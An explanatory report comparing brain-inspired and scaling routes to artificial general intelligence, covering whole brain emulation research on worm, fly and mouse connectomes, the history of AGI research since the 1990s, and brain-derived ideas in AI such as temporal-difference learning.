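# Brain-inspired and scaling routes to artificial general intelligence, and the growth of AGI research since 2013

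## What are the two routes, and where did AGI research stand in 2013?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most cognitive work at about human level or better. Researchers disagree about how to build it. Some expect it to come from copying or imitating the human brain. Others expect it to come from scaling, which means improving existing machine-learning methods mainly by giving them more computation, more data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Still others doubt both routes and think a new method will be needed. In 2013 few AI researchers were trying to build AGI. By 2026 many of the largest AI organisations had declared it their goal.

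### What counts as AGI

The definition above is one of many. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that there is no agreed definition and that many come from companies selling AI systems, so a definition easily becomes a description of a company's own best model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, compares several. OpenAI's founding charter defines AGI by a system's ability to do most economically valuable work, but doesn't specify which tasks qualify or how many count as "most". A psychometric definition instead divides general intelligence into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and measures an AI system in each by adapting tests that psychologists use on people.

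"Human level" is an imprecise standard in any of these definitions. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that a comparison with humans cannot formally define AGI, because people differ enormously in schooling, culture and access to tools, and there is no standard list of tasks on which to average them. This seems right as a point about mathematics, but it matters less in practice, since a system that did nearly all desk work as well as the people who do it now would qualify on almost any reading. The vagueness matters more for systems that are excellent at some things and poor at others. Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, has speculated that some current models already amount to a kind of AGI, citing the coding ability of the company's model Claude, which she compares to that of Anthropic's top engineers. But coding is only one of the many kinds of work included in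 "most cognitive work".

Generality may also have degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises a scheme that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, in which a system is either narrow or general, and physical skill adds to generality but is not required for it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel responded in 2025 with five levels, the highest of which covers every cognitive task that humans perform.

A deeper disagreement is whether AGI should be defined by what a system can already do or by what it could learn to do. Wang's online guide *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, last revised in February 2026) distinguishes the two. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are impressive by the first standard, but judging them by the second requires knowing how they handle problems unlike anything in their training.

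### How today's systems learn

A neural network is a large set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, stored as a number, and these numbers are the network's parameters. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the strength of its connection, adds up the results and passes a signal on. At first the strengths are random and the output is noise. During training, a program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the right answer, and works out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would reduce the error. It then shifts each parameter a little in the better direction, a method called gradient descent. After enough repetitions, the network gives good answers to examples it was not trained on, without anyone having written down the rules it follows.

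Pretraining is the first and largest stage in training a language model. The network is given a stretch of text and predicts the next piece, and gradient descent adjusts its parameters to reduce the error. The correct answer is already in the text, so nobody has to label the data, and anything people have put online or into books can serve as training material. To predict well, the network has to learn grammar, many facts and how arguments usually proceed.

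Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning by trial and error from rewards. The model attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For language models, the scores at first came mostly from people, who rewarded the answers they liked, but they increasingly come from automatic checkers that test whether a program runs or a proof holds. Transformer's 2026 article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* credits this kind of RL with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use. The article also says that most of what the models know still comes from pretraining, which would mean that RL improves how they use knowledge more than it adds to it.

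### Degrees of likeness to the brain

The term "brain-inspired" covers very different projects. The most literal is whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain that is detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. The data needed would include a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Part of the appeal is that researchers could build an emulation without a theory of intelligence if they could copy an intelligent brain accurately enough.

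A looser approach takes algorithms from neuroscience without copying any particular brain. One example is Hierarchical Temporal Memory (HTM), whose designers started from a layer of cells in the neocortex, the outer sheet of the mammalian brain. They wrote a program based on what they thought that layer does: store sequences, predict the next input, and keep learning while in use. Wang classes HTM with projects that try to reproduce the brain's structure. He says all of them face the problem that some biological details may be impossible to reproduce and others pointless. Designers have to guess which details matter before they have a working system to test their guesses on.

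Cognitive architectures model the mind as psychologists describe it, without modelling brain tissue. ACT-R, one of the best known, has a store of if-then rules. When several rules fit the current situation, the program uses an equation to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each, and carries out the one with the highest value. Another equation determines whether the program can recall a given fact, and how quickly, based on the context and its past use of that fact. Researchers give people the same task as the program, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and check whether its performance matches theirs. Soar, another long-running architecture, focuses more on getting the functions of a mind to work together than on matching human data. Its designers long tried to use only one kind of permanent memory and one learning mechanism, but later added reinforcement learning and separate memories for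 facts and past episodes.

Artificial neural networks resemble the brain in general outline but not in much detail, and some designs are not based on the brain at all. AIXI, for instance, is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises its expected reward in any computable environment. It combines decision theory, which identifies the best action when the probabilities of all outcomes are known, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which can predict a sequence when they are not. No computer can run AIXI, although its proponents have described a cut-down version with limits on running time and program length. Another design, Cyc, was an attempt to give a machine common sense by writing out a million or more facts and rules in a formal language.

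Scaling is a policy about what to do with an existing method, so strictly speaking it does not belong on this ladder. A laboratory could in principle scale HTM, but companies have scaled neural networks, which puts the scaling route at "loose inspiration", well below emulation but above AIXI.

Similar behaviour also does not imply similar mechanisms. Wang sorts projects by what they try to reproduce, and he groups ChatGPT with ACT-R because he takes both to aim at behaving as humans do, though their mechanisms are very different.

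### Why the opposition is one of degree

Both routes trace back to the perceptron, an algorithm modelled on neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s. Its units change the strength of their connections with experience. The New York Times expected great things of it, including consciousness. But by 1971 the field had turned to rules that programmers wrote by hand. In one example from Transformer, researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules, which left out whatever the doctors knew but could not put into words. The field later returned to Rosenblatt's approach, and every large language model today is a neural network with many layers of units that descend from his.

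So language models, which people are now scaling, use an idea that a psychologist took from the nervous system. Ideas have also passed from AI to neuroscience. Rich Sutton and Andrew Barto described temporal difference learning, an RL algorithm, in the 1980s, years before anyone recognised the same algorithm in the brain's dopamine system.

Language models retain little from biology beyond the idea of simple units with adjustable connections. The task of predicting text and the arrangement of units that most such models use (the "transformer", which Google researchers introduced in 2017) were engineering choices. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs the research organisation Convergent Research, told the publication Transformer that the present paradigm is "not very neuroscience based". The two camps disagree about how much more AI needs to take from the brain, if anything.

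AGI might need nothing more from the brain, and scaling could still fail. The third possibility is that AGI will come from new engineered methods that owe little to the brain. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, wants systems that learn entirely from their own experience, without human data to imitate. Others work on neurosymbolic AI, which couples a language model to explicit concepts and logical rules, or on world models, internal models that predict how a situation will change, including in response to actions. Some of this work also overlaps with the brain-inspired route. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, champions a world-model design loosely inspired by the brain, and some neurosymbolic researchers borrow from cognitive science. Unlike supporters of the other two routes, supporters of the third would accept ideas from any source, provided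 the result worked.

### The field in 2013

The scaling route barely had a name at this point. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a poll of AI experts from 2012 and 2013 in which they offered a list of 17 answers to the question of what might contribute most to human-level machines. Whole brain emulation was on it, and so were integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms from computational neuroscience. Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets appeared as separate items. Nothing on the list stood for putting those together and making everything bigger, though respondents could tick more than one box. (The most popular choice was cognitive science.)

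According to Müller and Bostrom, AI began in the 1950s with the ambition of simulating every feature of intelligence, and its founders soon promised general human-level AI within a few decades. By the time of the poll, most researchers saw that vision only as a distant guiding idea, worked on specific scientific and engineering problems, and kept away from the cognitive sciences. A "small minority" thought the time had come to pursue general AI directly as a technical aim.

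This is the judgement of two well-placed observers, not a count, but the available numbers fit it. Müller and Bostrom hosted the main AGI conference in Oxford in December 2012, and together with a companion meeting on the risks of AGI it had 111 participants. For their poll, they also wrote to the Greek association for AI, which had about 250 members. Attendance at one meeting understates the size of a field, but an international field whose annual meeting was less than half the size of one small country's professional society was not large.

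Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could replace people in almost any industrial or military job. He added that their builders might model them on the brain but did not have to.

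His usage did not catch on. The term spread from a book that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing around 2002 under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he found that title too controversial and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), a chapter for the same book, already used the term that August. The obvious alternative, "strong AI", implied that everyone else's work was weak, and philosophers already used it for the claim that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel liked that the new term echoed the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. He also conceded that no real system would ever be completely general.

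Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial general intelligence*, said that AGI research had so far kept "a very low profile". They distinguished this research by its aim of engineering general intelligence in the short term. According to Wang, mainstream AI gradually moved away from general-purpose systems in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the problem had proved so hard, and calls for a return began to appear between about 2004 and 2007. Around 40 researchers attended the first AGI workshop in 2006. Because the mainstream was still unconvinced, AGI researchers started their own society, an annual conference in 2008 and a journal in 2009.

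AGI researchers never agreed on what they were building. Wang and Goertzel, introducing a 2012 volume on the field's foundations, treated the precise definition of AGI as something the field had to work out. Some researchers wanted to develop separate abilities and then connect them, some to design the whole architecture and then fill in its modules, and others to grow everything from a single core technique. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, the roadmap that Müller and Bostrom cite for the label, drew on developmental psychology and proposed seven test scenarios as milestones. Goertzel's survey *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014) described a broad community that had emerged in recent years. That community could still have been a "small minority", since it had started so small.

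This community mostly did not train very large neural networks. The books that Wang lists from its members in these years cover Soar, OpenCog (a software framework for a complete artificial mind), a logic for reasoning with insufficient knowledge, and an architecture built around motivation. One exception was a chapter in the 2012 volume on deep reinforcement learning as a foundation for AGI. But for the most part, the people who said they wanted general intelligence were not the ones improving the technique that companies would later scale.

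In 2013 the term "AGI" was still associated with a particular group of researchers, so Müller and Bostrom left it out of their questionnaire to avoid tying the poll to that group. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) instead, and defined it as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that he or she could not say what a typical human was. "AGI" lost its association with one group when companies adopted the term. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, a hostile account, describes how OpenAI and others took it up in the 2010s and later made it central to their marketing. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* lists dozens of AGI projects.

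That growth is not good evidence that researchers have found the right route. In 1971, far more of them worked on hand-written rules than on neural networks such as the perceptron, yet today's language models came from the neglected approach. Whether a route leads to AGI depends on facts about brains, algorithms and computers, while the number of people working on it depends on careers, companies and fashion. Forecasting when AGI will arrive and deciding how much to invest in it require understanding both, because extra researchers and money bring AGI closer only if the work they go into leads there.

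## Could general intelligence be reached by copying a brain?

Whole brain emulation means reproducing a human brain's physical processes on a computer. If those processes produce the brain's intelligence, a close enough copy should be as intelligent as the person whose brain it reproduces. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew up a roadmap for doing this after a workshop in Oxford. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field's progress and estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it.

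Both works distinguish a simulation, which only has to give the right outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal processes as the original. Zanichelli and colleagues use the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer well, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. A true emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

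### From tissue to a running model

The work starts while the animal is alive. Researchers usually engineer its neurons to produce a protein that glows when the neurons are active, and film the glow through a microscope. Modellers will need these recordings to set the model's parameters and check its predictions.

In the next stage, which destroys the brain, technicians fix the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images, follows each neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. People then correct the software's mistakes, a step called proofreading, to produce a map of the neurons and synapses called a connectome.

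At this point the modellers know which neurons connect, but not what each one does with its inputs, so they have to choose a model of the neuron. A simple one is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, which has a single voltage. Incoming signals raise or lower the voltage, which leaks away over time, and the neuron fires when the voltage crosses a threshold. More detailed models divide each neuron into many compartments and calculate the flow of charged atoms through the channels in each. The computer then updates every neuron many times per simulated second, ideally with a simulated body and surroundings attached. To test the model, researchers compare its activity with recordings they didn't use to build it, and its behaviour with the animal's.

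### How much detail, and how much computing?

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from whole modules of thought at the top to quantum interactions at the bottom. Emulation is feasible only if the details below some level don't matter. Computers have such a level. For example, software that copies an old games console can ignore the currents in its chips and track only the bits. Nobody knows whether the brain has such a level, or where it is. Most experts at the workshop guessed that it lay between levels 4 and 6.

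| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Computation (FLOP/s) | Earliest year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking network | When each neuron fires; the state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 to 2042 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, currents and voltages | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033 to 2068 |
| 6. Metabolome | Also the concentrations of about 100 chemicals in each compartment | 1,000,000 | 10²⁵ | 2044 to 2087 |

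These figures are for a human brain running in real time. At level 6, for example, the model tracks 10¹⁸ quantities and updates each one 10,000 times a second. Each update takes about 1,000 operations, so the total is 10²⁵ operations a second. The early dates assume that computing gets cheaper at the pace of supercomputers, and the late ones at the pace of ordinary machines. The estimates are rough (the inputs for level 4 actually multiply out to 10¹⁹), but Sandberg and Bostrom note that a tenfold error moves the date by only about five years. They concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough.

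Based on the 2025 figures, computing no longer appears to be the main obstacle, at least for simple neuron models. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s, and the whole mouse brain about 10¹⁴. A single modern AI chip can calculate that fast, but it has 288 gigabytes of memory and the model would need one to two terabytes. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take roughly 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, somewhat below the roadmap's level 4.

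One team has run a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics chips. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. The model doesn't copy any particular person's wiring, because nobody has mapped every connection in a human brain. The team instead estimated the connections between three-millimetre cubes of brain from MRI scans, then tuned the model until its activity matched scans of people looking at pictures.

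### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with about 300 neurons. Biologists published its wiring diagram, or connectome, in 1986 after 15 years of work, tracing neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens. There are now about ten worm connectomes, and an ordinary home computer can run a model with that many neurons, but no simulation reproduces everything the worm does.

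OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has built a simulated worm that crawls. Researchers had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the modellers filled in other values from related channels in other species. Signals in the model also ran only from the neurons to the body, without sensory feedback.

BAAIWorm, from 2024, closes that loop. Its simulated worm senses a chemical in the water and zigzags towards it as a real one does. The model covers 136 neurons, less than half the worm's total. Its builders checked five of them against electrical recordings and assigned values to the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions. An optimisation program then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms. This is an achievement, but reproducing one behaviour with fitted synapses and less than half the neurons is well short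 of emulating a brain, and the worm is by far the easiest case.

### The fly

In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing, and manual corrections took about 33 person-years.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a working model the same year. They used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, took the number of synapses between each pair from the connectome, and relied on another team's predictions of which neurons excite their neighbours and which inhibit them. They fitted only one number, a strength that applies to every synapse in the brain. To choose it, they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and adjusted the strength until a neuron that helps to extend the fly's mouthparts fired at about 80 per cent of its maximum. The model then made predictions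 about feeding and grooming, such as which neurons a fly needs in order to start eating. Of 164 predictions that the team could check against experiments, 91 per cent were right. (Shiu is also one of the authors of the 2025 review that reports this figure.)

This is probably the best evidence so far that wiring alone can explain much of what a brain does, but it covers only two well-studied circuits. Unlike real neurons, the simulated ones were silent until stimulated. The model also had no body, so "grooming" meant activity in the neurons that control grooming.

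Other groups started from the body. A model by Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) walks and flies convincingly, including sharp turns, but its controller is an ordinary artificial neural network trained by reinforcement learning and by imitating real flies' movements. Eon Systems, a startup where Shiu works, claims to have connected his brain model to an existing simulated body. According to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, the company's video shows the fly moving its legs, rubbing its front feet together and drinking. Eon published its code for the brain, but The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the company had not yet released the new part, the link between brain and body. Outsiders would need to see that link, because software that can already generate walking movements can make a few neurons'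 activity look like walking.

The same problem affects a wave of demonstrations from September 2026, after the release of a male fly's connectome with about 166,000 neurons across the brain and nerve cord. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) describes one in which the fly's brain plays the video game Doom. The programmer fed each frame into the fly's sensory neurons, chose how the resulting activity would trigger the controls, and stimulated two dopamine cells whenever the player took damage. Leong thinks such projects validate the map's practical use. Mineault looked at the source code where he could find it and concluded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that most of the demonstrations do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly in the title had overlearned one track of a rhythm game, made little use of what it saw, and could not play other tracks.

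### The mouse, and the distance to a human

MICrONS, a consortium that published its main results in 2025, mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The volume contains about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a fly's whole brain, and 523 million synapses, about ten times as many as the fly's. Before removing the tissue, the team recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living mouse, so researchers can compare what neurons did with how they were connected. The map and recordings do not reproduce any behaviour. The map covers 0.2 per cent of the mouse's brain, and by January 2025 people had proofread only about 1,700 of its axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output.

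A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times the fly's 139,000. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. The step from worm to fly, also an increase of nearly 500 times, took 38 years.

Imaging depends on volume, however, and the gap in volume is wider. A fly's brain takes up about 0.04 cubic millimetres and a human's about 1.2 million, or 30 million times as much. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that scanning a human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. The images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes before compression, compared with about 16 zettabytes of digital storage worldwide in 2025.

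The cost of mapping a brain has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the worm to about $100 for recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping a human brain's neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. Another fall of the same proportion would bring that to about $50 billion, which a government could afford, although human neurons are larger and harder to trace than a fish's. In the largest piece of human cortex mapped so far, about a cubic millimetre, reviewers spent more than three and a half hours on each neuron they corrected, and the first release contained 104 corrected cells.

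In the United States, much of the money for closing this gap comes from the BRAIN Initiative, a federal programme that President Obama announced in 2013 to develop tools for studying the brain. In 2023 it committed $150 million over five years to 11 projects on brain wiring. Two of them each aimed to map up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, about 2 per cent of the whole. One of these, a $33 million effort led by Harvard, seems to have lost its federal funding because of changes in federal priorities in early 2025, though its technical work was continuing without it.

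### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Even a perfect human connectome would not contain enough information to simulate the brain. An electron microscope shows that a synapse exists and how large it is, but gives little information about which receptors it contains, and so about how strongly one neuron drives another. Shiu's team assumed that every synapse in the fly had the same strength, but nobody knows how well that assumption would work for a human brain.

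Neurons also communicate outside their synapses. In one experiment on the worm, researchers activated neurons with light and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often did not follow the routes expected from the wiring, partly because neurons release chemicals that act at a distance. The worm's genes encode more than 300 small signalling proteins called neuropeptides, but no worm simulation in the 2025 review includes them. Shiu's fly model contains dopamine neurons but treats dopamine only as a signal that excites other neurons.

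For general intelligence, the most serious omission from a connectome is learning. A connectome records the brain's connections at one moment, but learning changes those connections as synapses strengthen, weaken, form and disappear. The rules that govern these changes are not visible in a slice of dead tissue. An emulation without them might keep the skills the brain had at death, but it could not acquire new ones. Sandberg and Bostrom's standard for emulating a human includes the full human capacity to learn.

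Recordings from living brains can supply some of the missing information, and researchers are collecting them in small animals. One team filmed about 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish larva for two hours and is now mapping the same fish's wiring. Another technique swells brain tissue in a gel until a light microscope can resolve its synapses, while keeping labels attached to particular proteins. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human will never be possible. They plan to learn from small animals how structure determines function, and then apply those rules to a human map. This could work, but emulating a person would then require discovering those rules as well as building a map with a very large number of microscopes.

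### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The best-known attempts to build a detailed brain model came before the large connectomes. Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne in 2005, mainly with Swiss government money, and said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. In 2013 the European Union chose his larger proposal, the Human Brain Project, as a ten-year programme with an announced budget of about €1 billion.

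Blue Brain's most significant recent model, released in 2024, covers 36 cubic millimetres of rat cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Its builders had no connectome to copy, so they placed digital neurons of 60 shapes at realistic densities, connected them where their branches came close together, and removed connections until the totals matched measurements from real tissue. They tuned the ion channels in a similar way. The model's spontaneous activity resembles a living rat's, as does its response when the modellers inject current into neurons to imitate the touch of a whisker. The model does not reproduce behaviour, and a rat's cortex is far smaller and simpler than a human brain.

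The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac has criticised Blue Brain's method because it yields a brain that is only statistically realistic. The connections are plausible guesses, and their real pattern may depend on more than how close neurons are to each other. Zanichelli and colleagues add that many different parameter settings can produce similar activity, so matching the data does not show that a model's mechanism is right. They also credit the project with methods of combining scattered data, and note that later mouse models drew on these methods. Markram defended the approach by arguing that building a model is the way to find out which data are missing.

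In 2014, soon after the Human Brain Project began, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter to the European Commission criticizing its management and its narrow focus on simulation, which many of them thought premature. After mediation, the project changed its leadership and put more effort into shared tools. It ended in 2023 and cost about €600 million, of which the EU paid roughly two-thirds. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, an online research platform called EBRAINS, and models of individual patients' brains that may help surgeons treat epilepsy. Defenders reasonably consider these a good return for neuroscience. The project failed to simulate a human brain, but it never had an accurate map of one, so its failure is weak evidence about whether copying would work with such a map.

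### Does copying avoid the need for a theory?

The main attraction of emulation is that it needs no theory of intelligence. This claim depends on a distinction Sandberg and Bostrom draw between knowing how a piece of cortex is organised and responds to signals, and knowing why it is organised that way. In principle, emulation requires only knowing how. If the parts and their local interactions are right, intelligence should emerge even if nobody can explain it. Other routes to AGI have no comparable guarantee, because the human brain is the only system we know to be generally intelligent.

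Shiu's fly model gives the argument some support, because it predicted which neurons mattered in the feeding circuit even though nobody had programmed in each neuron's purpose. But another 2024 fly model, by Lappalainen and colleagues, suggests the opposite. They mapped the connections in part of the fly's visual system, assumed that its job was to detect motion, and trained the unknown synaptic strengths until the network did that job. Its neurons then responded much as the real ones do. The model relied on a theory of the circuit's purpose to make up for missing measurements, and no such theory is available for the parts of a human brain used to plan a career or follow a legal argument.

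The usual objection to emulation is that the knowledge gathered while pursuing it would probably produce brain-inspired AI first. An emulation needs nearly everything to be right at once, including the scan, the tracing, the chemistry and the learning rules. An AI designer can take one useful principle from an incomplete picture, combine it with ordinary engineering and test it the same week. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves expected partial results to be useful for AI, and listed AI among the technologies that might overtake emulation.

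This objection depends on partial results bringing understanding, which they might not. An emulator might need accurate facts about ion channels that are of no use to an engineer. If scanning alone were enough, researchers could in theory achieve emulation without gaining any useful insight along the way.

The evidence since 2008 makes it unlikely that general intelligence will be reached by copying a brain. Scanning alone has not been enough even for the worm, and the current plan for larger brains is to work out general rules for how neurons behave and learn. Designers of brain-inspired AI would want the same rules, and could use them without waiting for a human connectome. Sandberg and Bostrom thought in 2008 that computers could already simulate a fruit fly's brain. Mapping that brain took another 16 years, and the first model built on the map still needed an experimenter to start its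 activity.

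## Could it be reached by borrowing the brain's principles?

Borrowing the brain's principles does not require scanning a brain, but a designer still has to work out which principles matter for intelligence. People who favour this route often point to the history of AI. *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022), a manifesto by 27 neuroscientists and AI researchers, calls neuroscience "an essential driver" of progress in AI. Gershman (2024) reviewed much of the same history in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* and concluded that the brain had inspired AI researchers only loosely, and that ideas had mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience.

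### What AI has already borrowed

The clearest example of borrowing from the brain is the convolutional network, which came to dominate image recognition. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that certain cells in a cat's visual cortex each respond to light in one small part of the scene. Kunihiko Fukushima based an artificial network on their recordings in 1980, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network of this type to read handwritten digits. A convolutional network slides one small detector across the whole image, so if it learns to find an edge in one corner, it can find that edge anywhere.

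Sliding a single detector also departs from biology. Gershman points out that the cells Hubel and Wiesel recorded were not copies of one another. They differed in shape, and each covered a patch of the scene between 4 and 10 degrees across. Fukushima took the general layout from the brain but ignored these differences. This simplification helped his successors make the design practical, because a shared detector has far fewer parameters to learn.

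Experience replay is a less clear case of borrowing from the brain. A network that learns from a continuous stream of experience tends to overwrite old lessons with new ones. With replay, the program stores its experiences and keeps retraining on random samples of them. DeepMind used the method in its Atari-playing programs and described it as biologically inspired. The relevant theory is that of complementary learning systems, in which the hippocampus records events quickly and the cortex absorbs them slowly. *Neuroplasticity Meets Artificial Intelligence* presents that pairing as a model for machines with separate fast and slow learning parts. But the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin described experience replay in 1992, three years before the best-known statement of the theory, so research on the hippocampus probably encouraged engineers to adopt a method they already had.

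### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference (TD) learning went from computer science to neuroscience. It addresses a basic difficulty in reinforcement learning: rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them. A TD learner keeps a running prediction of how much reward is still to come, and learns whenever that prediction changes. Write V(now) for the reward it predicts from the present situation and V(next) for its prediction one step later. The TD error, δ, is

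δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is any reward that arrives during the step and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The learner then corrects its earlier prediction by a fraction α of the error:

V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

Suppose a mouse smells an odour, then hears a click, then gets a drop of water worth 1. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5, and let both predictions start at 0.

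| Trial | Error between odour and click | Error when the water arrives | Value of odour afterwards | Value of click afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| After many | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

On the first trial, the mouse learns only that clicks are good. On the second, the odour leads to a click, which the mouse already values, so the odour gains value too, even though water doesn't immediately follow it. Credit moves backwards one step at a time, and the learner never has to remember the whole sequence.

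By the end of training the water produces no error, because the mouse expects it. The odour does produce one if it comes without warning, because it raises the prediction from 0 to 0.9 (an error of 0.81 after discounting). If the water doesn't come, the error is −1. In the mid-1990s researchers who knew both fields noticed that dopamine neurons behave the same way. In a trained animal they respond strongly to an unexpected reward and less to an expected one. They also respond to the cue, and fire less when an expected reward doesn't arrive. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020), in *Dopamine and temporal difference learning*, describe the resulting theory as one of the most successful quantitative theories in neuroscience.

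Zador and colleagues nevertheless credit biology for reinforcement learning, arguing that studies of animal behaviour and neural activity directly inspired it. Studies of behaviour did contribute, as Rich Sutton and Andrew Barto, who developed the TD algorithm, published a model of Pavlovian conditioning in 1981. But Gershman notes that their later account, which used TD, drew on largely the same animal data. In the years between, they had worked out the structure of the mathematical problem. The dopamine findings came too late to contribute.

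The same thing happened with a newer version of TD, called distributional TD. Standard TD learns one prediction, the average reward, while distributional TD trains many predictors side by side, some optimistic and some pessimistic, which together represent the whole range of possible outcomes. After computer scientists found that this improved game-playing programs, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and collaborators at Harvard looked for it in recordings from mice. They found that individual dopamine cells do encode different predictions of reward, and they could reconstruct the spread of rewards in the experiment from the cells' firing. They took this as a sign that AI research was on the right track. Gershman calls such cases convergence and thinks they are a better guide than inspiration. In his view, an algorithm that engineers invent and neuroscientists then find in the brain is probably a good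 one.

It is still uncertain how close the match is. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) used light to activate a group of mouse neurons that carry something like V. They tried seven patterns of stimulation, including steady pulses and rising and falling ramps, and each time the dopamine response followed the TD error of the pattern. This is strong evidence because the experimenters controlled the input instead of relying on a correlation.

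*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that standard TD does not predict. Mice that received a tone and a reward about once a minute needed 94 pairings on average to learn the connection, while mice that waited ten minutes between pairings needed only about nine. Both groups took about the same total time, so nine-tenths of the first group's pairings had added nothing. In TD models, the modeller chooses the learning rate α, and the theory does not tie it to the gap between rewards. Burke and colleagues explain the result with a different algorithm, in which a reward prompts the animal to look back for what preceded it. If they are right, the brain has a learning rule that engineers haven't yet borrowed, though spacing out examples would not help a program that can process a million of them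 in an hour.

### NeuroAI and the embodied Turing test

Zador and colleagues call research that combines neuroscience and AI "NeuroAI". They think AI should have started with perception and movement instead of abstract thought. Abstract thought, which they call "a new trick" after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and it depends on skills of perception and movement that animals evolved over hundreds of millions of years. On this view, most of the work of building general intelligence is matching an animal such as a mouse, and the step from there to a human is much smaller.

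They therefore propose an embodied Turing test. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if a judge who converses with it can't tell it from a person. In the embodied version, a robotic or simulated animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the real species. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam. Researchers would start with worms and flies and work up through fish and rodents to primates, reusing what worked for the simpler animals.

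Zador and colleagues suggest several principles to borrow along the way. Low-level circuits for movement could run semi-independently, as they do in animals, with higher ones stepping in to guide them. Movements that first need slow planning could turn into fast reflexes. Artificial neurons could stay silent most of the time, as real ones do, to save energy. Training the language model GPT-3 took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, whereas a brain runs on about 20 watts and could run for some 5,700 years on the same energy. (The comparison is a little unfair, since one trained model can serve millions of people.)

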